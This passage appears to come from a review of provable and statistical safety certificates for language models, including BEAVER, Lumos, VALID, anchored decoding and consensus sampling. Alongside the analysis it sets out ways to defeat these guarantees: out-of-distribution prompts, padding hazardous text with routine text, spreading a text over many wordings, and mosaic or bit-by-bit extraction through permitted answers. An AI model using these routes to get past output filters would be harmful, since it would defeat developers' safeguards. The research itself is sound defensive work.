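If 300 draws produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. A two-sided range raises the limit to 1.2% because it reserves half of the 5% error allowance for errors in the other direction. Lowering the one-sided limit to one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure, and a single failure in that many draws would raise it to 1.6 in a million.

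Scholten and colleagues apply the same formula to many responses to one prompt. If each draw is instead a new prompt with one sampled response, the formula bounds the probability that a random prompt gets a bad response. BEAVER allows a third version, in which its bound covers all possible responses to each prompt, so only the prompts need to be sampled.

### Writing down the distribution

A statistical certificate holds only for the distribution from which the prompts were drawn, so the program that generates them is part of the specification. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for such specifications. A user describes the possible scenarios as a graph whose nodes might be questions, people or objects, with edges between related ones. The Lumos program picks random parts of the graph, inserts them into a template to make prompts, checks the model's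 responses and computes a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval from the results. The language ensures that the draws are independent, which is easy to get wrong in an ordinary script.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to certify that Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images, responds safely at most 10% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts.

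Wadhwa and colleagues also drew their 300 prompts per task at random. For each task, a program generated between 4,096 and 10,000 prompts by combining requests with invented personas and randomly inserted sentences such as "Do not redact the email address". The table gives the 95% ranges for the share of prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
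|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

Wadhwa and colleagues state in their introduction that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts are risky on all tasks, but the table supports this only for email addresses. Even the email figure may include guesses, because the prompt shows five addresses from the same domain, and a model can sometimes work out the sixth from the person's name without having memorised it.

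Only the lower end of each range is a bound on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves many prompts undecided and the calculation counts those as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe. The other 104 could be either, so the true share in the sample could be as high as 53%, far above the 22.8% in the table. A developer using such a result in an inability argument would have to count every undecided prompt as risky.

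These collections are also small enough that sampling was hardly necessary. At the average speed Wadhwa and colleagues report, BEAVER could check all 4,096 coding prompts in less than six hours. Checking them all would replace the statistical range with a complete count, though still only for those prompts.

### Certificates for conversations

A user can also approach a dangerous subject over several messages. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify how often this succeeds. They build a graph that links harmful questions to others with similar meanings, then generate random conversations from it. In the simplest version, they choose each question independently. In a second, each question must be a neighbour of the last, which keeps the conversation coherent. A third adapts the questions to the conversation so far. Another language model judges whether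 any response is catastrophic, and the Clopper-Pearson method converts the number of catastrophic conversations into bounds on their probability.

For the worst model, the lower bound reached 70%. In an article for general readers, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?* (2026), members of the team identify this model as DeepSeek-R1, on questions about cybercrime. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did best, and the article attributes Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in filters that block unsafe content. The certificate therefore covers the model together with its filters and would not apply if someone obtained the weights alone.

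In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) attempt a stronger guarantee, one that holds for the worst attacker within stated limits. If each turn is safe with probability at least p whatever the attacker does, then all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound falls to 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

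They propose replacing p with β, the guaranteed probability that a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves most of its margin of safety, and they claim an improvement whenever β is larger than p. But β cannot be larger than p if both refer to the same attacks, because any turn that preserves the margin also keeps the conversation safe. Their separate method, which groups similar conversations, can improve the bound if the conversation rarely moves between groups.

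The experiments also limit the attacker to changing up to five characters in a reference message. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks, which gradually change the subject of the conversation, fall outside the guarantee. Their certificate therefore allows for an attacker's choices but covers little more than typing errors. Wang and colleagues' certificate covers real changes of subject, but only on average.

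### When an adversary chooses the prompt

A failure rate describes the average case, not the worst case that an inability claim is about. The difference matters because attackers choose their prompts rather than drawing them from the developer's distribution, and they can keep trying until one works.

Suppose a developer tests 300 random prompts, sees no failure and certifies a failure rate below 1%. In Feng and Stiller's experiment with memorised secrets, some models leaked the secret on no more than seven of 4,096 prompts. A model that leaks on seven would pass the developer's test 60% of the time. The certificate would be correct, since the true rate is 0.17%, but anyone who found one of the seven prompts could still extract the secret and share the prompt with others.

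Random sampling is efficient because it tolerates rare failures, so it loses this advantage when a claim allows none. If one of N equally likely prompts is risky, the failure rate is 1/N. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3N random draws with no failures, three times as many checks as testing every prompt once.

An attacker can also use prompts from outside the distribution. If the program only generates English prompts with a persona, a request in another language has a probability of zero, and the certified rate would be the same whether the model refused it or answered in full. Kezins and colleagues assumed that harmful prompts follow fitted bell curves, so their coverage figures for toxicity classifiers have the same weakness.

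Chaudhary and colleagues reply that some failures are inevitable in such a large input space, so practical certification has to be statistical, and that a statistical guarantee is the strongest attainable for deployed models. This reasonably describes what outsiders can establish about most existing models, but it is too pessimistic about systems that developers design to be certified, some of which have bounds that also hold for adversarial prompts.

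A better defence of these certificates is that other people can check their figures. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish a certified rate for each oracle and prompt distribution, which anyone with the weights could recompute. Two laboratories that run the same program should get nearly the same range, whereas red-teaming results can vary with the team's skill. The ranges also show when a comparison between models is justified. Under these attacks, Qwen3-4B is clearly less risky than Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, but the results for email addresses do not show that any of the five models leaks less than the others.

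The bound is of little use unless the distribution is well chosen. If the distribution is published, a developer could train a model to refuse its personas and inserted sentences, and the certified rate would fall even if other attacks worked as well as before. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that a Lumos specification is easy to modify as new attacks appear, which would help, but every change makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones. An evaluator could keep part of the distribution secret and run it on every model, but that part would be harder for others to check.

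A high rate is much stronger evidence than a low one. If at least 42% of a set of adversarial prompts bring out a violation more than one time in ten, the model can plainly produce it, and a better choice of distribution would not change that. If the rate is near zero, the developer still has to justify the substitution step of the safety case, from the attacks in the program to the ones that people will actually write.

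## Guarantees that hold for every prompt by construction

A failure rate measured on sampled prompts gives no guarantee about a prompt that someone writes to defeat the system. Developers can avoid searching for such prompts by restricting what the system can output. A claim about all prompts can then have a short proof, though how useful the proof is depends on the restriction.

### Answers from an approved list

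The simplest system of this kind returns only answers from a list that people have approved beforehand. If they have checked every answer on the list, then

Pr[violation | x] = 0 for every prompt x,

because the system can't output anything else. The proof doesn't depend on the model that picks the answer. An attacker may manipulate that model, or its trainer may have hidden a trigger in it, but the user still receives an approved answer.

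*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a more flexible version that uses templates. An email assistant might have one template for meeting requests, with slots for the sender, date and topic, and another for overdue invoices. A language model chooses the template and software fills in the slots. People can check every template, but if a slot accepts free text, that text needs a separate check.

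An approved answer can still be wrong for the question. "Yes" is harmless by itself, but not as a reply to someone asking whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. To prevent this, the developer can also restrict the questions. A thousand permitted questions and a thousand answers make a million pairs to check. If each question always gets the same answer, only a thousand pairs need checking, and as Glukhov and colleagues point out, a lookup table can then replace the language model. Such a system is about as safe as a system can be, but far less useful than a language model.

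### A guide that never sees the prompt

Domain certification allows much more freedom. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health service whose chatbot should discuss only health, and an attacker who wants its help with tax fraud. They define two certificates. An atomic certificate for a response y is a number ε_y such that the system outputs y with probability at most ε_y, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is a single number ε that bounds the probability of each response in F, the set of forbidden responses, in the same way.

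Their method, VALID, combines a capable model L with a guide model G, a small model trained only on permitted text. L(y|x) is the probability that L writes y after prompt x. G(y) is the probability that the guide writes y without any prompt. For a response of N tokens, the procedure is as follows:

1. L writes a response y to the prompt.
2. Software computes L(y|x) and G(y), and releases y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold chosen by the developer.
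3. Otherwise it discards y and lets L try again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The proof takes only a few steps. Passing the test means that

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).

If this inequality fails for some prompt and response, the system never releases that response to that prompt. If it holds, L writes the response on any one attempt with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the finished system M satisfies

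M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x.

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so no prompt can raise the limit. The bound holds even for prompts that contain the forbidden text and ask the model to repeat it.

Emde and colleagues give the example of the response "The cow drinks milk". If a prompt asks L to repeat this sentence, L is very likely to write it, so the ratio is high and the test may reject it. If the prompt asks which animal drinks milk, L is less likely to write that exact sentence, so it may pass. An attacker's prompt may steer L toward unwanted behaviour, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, but the system stops releasing a particular forbidden text once L becomes too likely to write it.

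### What the bound says about a 100-token text

Suppose that a hazardous text has N = 100 tokens and that the developer sets k = 3 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/32 on average, or 2^−5, it spends five bits per token, and G(y) = 2^−500. The bound is then

2^300 · 2^−500 = 2^−200.

In practice, the system will never output this text. But if the guide assigns the text a higher probability, equivalent to only two bits per token, then G(y) = 2^−200 and the bound is 2^100. A probability can't exceed 1, so the certificate provides no guarantee.

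If the guide assigns a text of N tokens an average of b bits per token, the bound is T · 2^((k − b)N). The bound is useful only if b is larger than k, and it then gets stronger as the text gets longer, so a short secret is harder to protect than a long set of instructions. For a text of ten tokens at five bits each, the bound is 2^−20, or about one in a million.

The threshold grows with length because the ratio tends to grow with length even for good answers. If L assigns each token of an in-domain answer twice the probability that the guide does, the logarithm of the ratio rises by one bit per token, so a fixed threshold would reject every such answer beyond a certain length.

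### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains.

| Permitted domain | Large model L | Guide G | Out-of-domain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 109 million | News on other subjects, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 (8 billion) | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

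With k set so that the system rejected 10% of in-domain texts, 95% of the out-of-domain texts in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10^−10. These are strong bounds, and the guides take little compute to train. The medical one took about two hours on eight graphics processors.

A domain certificate is only as strong as its bound for the worst text in the set. For medical questions, a certificate of 10^−5 came with a false rejection rate of 15%. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved false rejections at most thresholds, while making the bound only five times larger.

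To measure how much certification reduces usefulness, they used PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right option and the test accepted the benchmark's own written answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a certificate of 10^−5 and 47.7% with one of 10^−10.

The guide's training questions came from the same source. On medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the score fell from 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which gives no guarantee about the worst text, to 14.1% with a certificate of 10^−10. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two benchmarks and expect that training the guide on similar questions would help. It probably would, but users of a real chatbot would also phrase things in ways that its guide's training data did not cover.

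Some of the certificates also depend on which texts the researchers left out. In the medical experiment, they concentrated on responses of at least ten tokens, since a phrase such as "10 million people every year" could answer a medical question or a geographical one. For computer science news, the most likely texts included nonsense such as a place name repeated many times, so they reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum. That is reasonable for judging how well the method works, but strictly speaking, a domain certificate must include the worst cases.

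### From all prompts to all outputs

An atomic certificate covers one exact text, but a hazardous procedure can be worded in a great many ways. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, built a tool for recording all the correct translations of a sentence and found that ordinary sentences have billions of them. A billion is about 2^30, so a 100-token text of five sentences, each with a billion wordings, would have about 2^150 wordings.

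In the example, each wording has a bound of 2^−200. If the guide finds them all equally unlikely, the probability that the system outputs any of them is at most

2^150 · 2^−200 = 2^−50,

or about one in 10^15. That is still an excellent guarantee, but it has little room for error. If the guide spent 4.5 bits per token instead of five, each bound would be 2^−150 and the total would be 1. A change in the average token probability from 3.1% to 4.4% would therefore remove the guarantee entirely, although the bound for each single wording would still look superb.

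This weakness is real, not just the result of a loose calculation. Suppose a prompt makes L spread its answers evenly over 2^200 hazardous wordings, each with probability 2^−200. Each wording would just pass the test, so the system would release a hazardous text every time without violating any atomic certificate. It may be hard to get a model to vary its wording that much, but an attacker could ask for unusual phrasing or random filler. The experiments used ordinary prompts from datasets, so they don't show how well such requests would work.

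Ordinary text can also mask a hazardous passage, because the test uses the average over the whole response. If routine medical advice averages two bits per token under the guide, adding just over 200 tokens of it to the 100-token passage brings the overall average below three bits, and the bound exceeds 1. The developer could limit response length or test each part separately, but this would cause more false rejections.

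For all forbidden texts of length N, the sum of the bounds is

2^(kN) · T · G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the total probability that the guide, writing without a prompt, produces one of them. The claim about all prompts has become a claim about this single number, which is real progress. But for N = 100 and k = 3, the number has to be far below 2^−300, and no amount of sampling from the guide could show that.

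Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable because F grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe it precisely, so they compute the domain certificate on a finite sample of out-of-domain texts. They suggest that a service handling ten requests per second, whose owner can accept one forbidden response from the sample per year, needs an ε of about 10^−9. This calculation works for one text, which would appear at most 0.3 times in a year's roughly 315 million requests, but not for a whole set. If the sample held 10,000 texts and all of them reached the limit, the total could be about 3,000 forbidden responses a year.

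The boundary of F is also uncertain. Emde and colleagues suggest leaving unintelligible strings out of it, since they harm nobody and attackers have no reason to want them. But a string that looks like gibberish may be encrypted instructions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the user may know any reversible code, a censor who judges outputs by their meaning has to permit everything or nothing. VALID handles such text better than a filter that looks for dangerous content, because the guide assigns most encrypted text an extremely low probability. The developer still shouldn't assume that encrypted text is harmless when deciding what to certify.

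An open-ended set of outputs is still preferable to an open-ended set of prompts, because an auditor can compute the bound for any given text with one run of the guide, and that bound holds for every possible prompt. No comparable calculation exists for an ordinary model. However, the auditor needs hazardous texts to check, which take expertise and care to obtain and handle, and will never have every wording.

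### Whether this suits a general-purpose model

A medical guide model assigns low probability to tax advice because its training data contains none. A general-purpose assistant needs a guide trained on enough biology to explain how viruses spread and enough code to assign adequate probability to a working program. That guide will also assign fairly high probability to many hazardous texts, since they share most of their vocabulary and style with harmless ones.

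In the worked example, a good answer to which L assigns one bit per token passes only if the guide assigns it at most four. For hazardous text, the guide must assign more than 4.5 bits per token, three for k and another 1.5 for the freedom of wording. The guide must therefore give hazardous text a noticeably lower probability per token than every useful answer. This is easy when separating Shakespeare from film reviews, but much harder when separating vaccine research from weapons research, or a program that tests a network's defences from one that attacks them.

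A larger guide would capture more meaning, but that doesn't necessarily make hazardous text less likely. In the medical experiment, guides with 60 million and 184 million parameters did clearly better than one with 27 million, though the largest was not best on every measure. Emde and colleagues say that a guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model on its subject but probably can't make its text on that subject safe.

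He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a much broader guide for a different purpose, to try to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. The guide is a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and it limits Llama 3.1 70B. At each token, software mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the large model as it can without exceeding a fixed allowance for divergence from the safe one. It carries unused allowance forward and starts with less if the large model seems to have memorised the prompt. The limit on total divergence holds for every prompt.

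At a setting that removed at least 75% of the measurable excess copying, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Text generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone. This is an impressive result for copyright, since the law protects an author's wording but not facts. It is also a reason for caution about inability claims, because the large model's factual knowledge passed through the restriction and hazardous knowledge might do the same.

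Two features also make the guarantee weaker than VALID's for this purpose. The safe model takes the prompt as input, so the developer still has to show that no prompt makes the safe model itself produce hazardous text, which is an inability claim about a smaller model. The main version also limits only the average divergence, not the worst case. Suppose the allowance is 20 bits and the safe model would produce some set of hazardous texts with probability 2^−200. A worst-case limit of 20 bits would keep the probability below 2^−180, but an average limit allows it to reach about 10%. He and colleagues also built a worst-case version, which did better on fluency but worse on factual accuracy. They suggest using the same approach to enforce safety restrictions, which would require a reference model chosen for that purpose.

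### Several models instead of one guide

A developer who can't tell which model is safe can require several to agree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that draws a response from one of several models at random and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. If s of the models are assumed to be safe, the algorithm releases the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them.

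Suppose there are three models and s is two. One model gives a response a probability of 20%, and the others give it 2% each. The average is 8% and the average of the two lowest is 2%, so the software releases the response a quarter of the times it draws it. The chance of drawing and releasing it in one round is 8% × 1/4 = 2%, the same as if the first model had also given it 2%.

After at most R rounds, the probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. This holds for any set of unsafe responses, so the number of wordings doesn't matter and nobody has to define the set beforehand. For example, if s is 2, R is 100, and the two safest models each have a one-in-a-million risk on some prompt, the system's risk is at most one in 10,000.

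The bound holds for each prompt, but it depends on how the models behave on that prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against hidden triggers than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more models than the method allows to be unsafe, while one jailbreak often works on many models. General-purpose models trained on similar data may also share hazardous knowledge, in which case their agreement provides no protection.

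Models also have to agree often enough for the system to be useful. If their overlap, measured as the chance of releasing a response in one round, is 1%, the system declines to answer 37% of the time after 100 rounds. Language models can have very little overlap on long responses, even when all of them are harmless. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that excludes models identified as unsafe for a task, and proves that the variant's risk stays below a threshold the developer can control.

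### Harm assembled from permitted answers

All these guarantees apply to single answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe mosaic prompts, in which a user divides a forbidden task into parts that each have ordinary uses, requests them in separate conversations and combines the answers. Every answer satisfies the specification, so the certificates remain true. A better oracle for harmful responses wouldn't help if it saw only one answer at a time, because no answer is harmful by itself.

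The attacker still needs to know how the parts fit together. A model doesn't reveal a secret just because it can output any letter of the alphabet, since the user would have to know the secret to ask for the right letters. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk varies. It is probably greatest where the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine.

In their worst case, the system has only two permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". If the underlying model can reproduce a forbidden text and follows instructions well, a user can ask it to convert the text to binary and report one digit at a time. A 100-token passage has about 400 characters, so at eight digits per character it takes about 3,200 answers, all permitted. In 2023 the researchers thought GPT-4 would struggle to do this reliably but expected later models to manage it. A lookup table is immune because it contains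 no model that can reproduce the text.

VALID doesn't close this channel either. If a routine sentence has a surprisal of two bits per token under the guide and k is three, the system releases the sentence even when L is certain to write it, so two such sentences can serve as "yes" and "no".

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves a related result about near access-freeness, the copyright guarantee from which VALID takes its basic idea. Near access-freeness requires each answer to be at most slightly more likely than it would be from a model that never had access to the protected work. Cohen constructs models that meet this requirement for every prompt, with an arbitrarily small margin, yet let a user reconstruct the entire training set through many queries.

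For example, suppose the safe model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, while the other model gives 51% to whichever side matches one binary digit of a secret. The two models are almost indistinguishable on any single answer, but the majority of 50,000 answers reveals the digit with an error rate below one in 10,000. The user can then repeat the process for the next digit. Cohen adds that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

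Consensus sampling has a similar limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. One response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 6.7 bits when R is 100, and the leaks add up over repeated use.

Developers can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. These measures are sensible, but they rely on judgements about users, who can open several accounts or work together, and they don't provide a theorem that covers every prompt.

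### The system and the model inside it

VALID's certificate applies to the complete system of L, the guide and the test. Emde and colleagues know of no certificate for a general model L that bounds its probabilities more tightly than at most 1. L still contains the hazardous knowledge, so someone who obtains its weights can run it without the test, and the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true of anchored decoding.

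Ordinary engineering changes can also break the guarantee. The proof assumes that the test uses the same probabilities the software draws the response from. If an engineer lowers the temperature but leaves the old probabilities in the test, the bound no longer holds. The software also has to finish a response before testing it, so a developer can't use this form of the test and show users each word as it is generated.

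A company that keeps its weights secure and offers a narrow service can meet these conditions. It can then honestly claim that no prompt will make the service produce a particular long text with more than a stated probability. This claim is about the service, so it would be misleading to present it as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

A developer who wants to publish weights could release only a model trained like the guide. This model would have had no direct access to the forbidden text and would probably resist retraining better than an unlearned model, but it would be much less capable. On a toy task of rearranging characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger general model. The released model would also lack a certificate of its own, because the bound uses the probabilities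 the guide assigns to texts without a prompt, and anyone who downloaded the model could prompt it.
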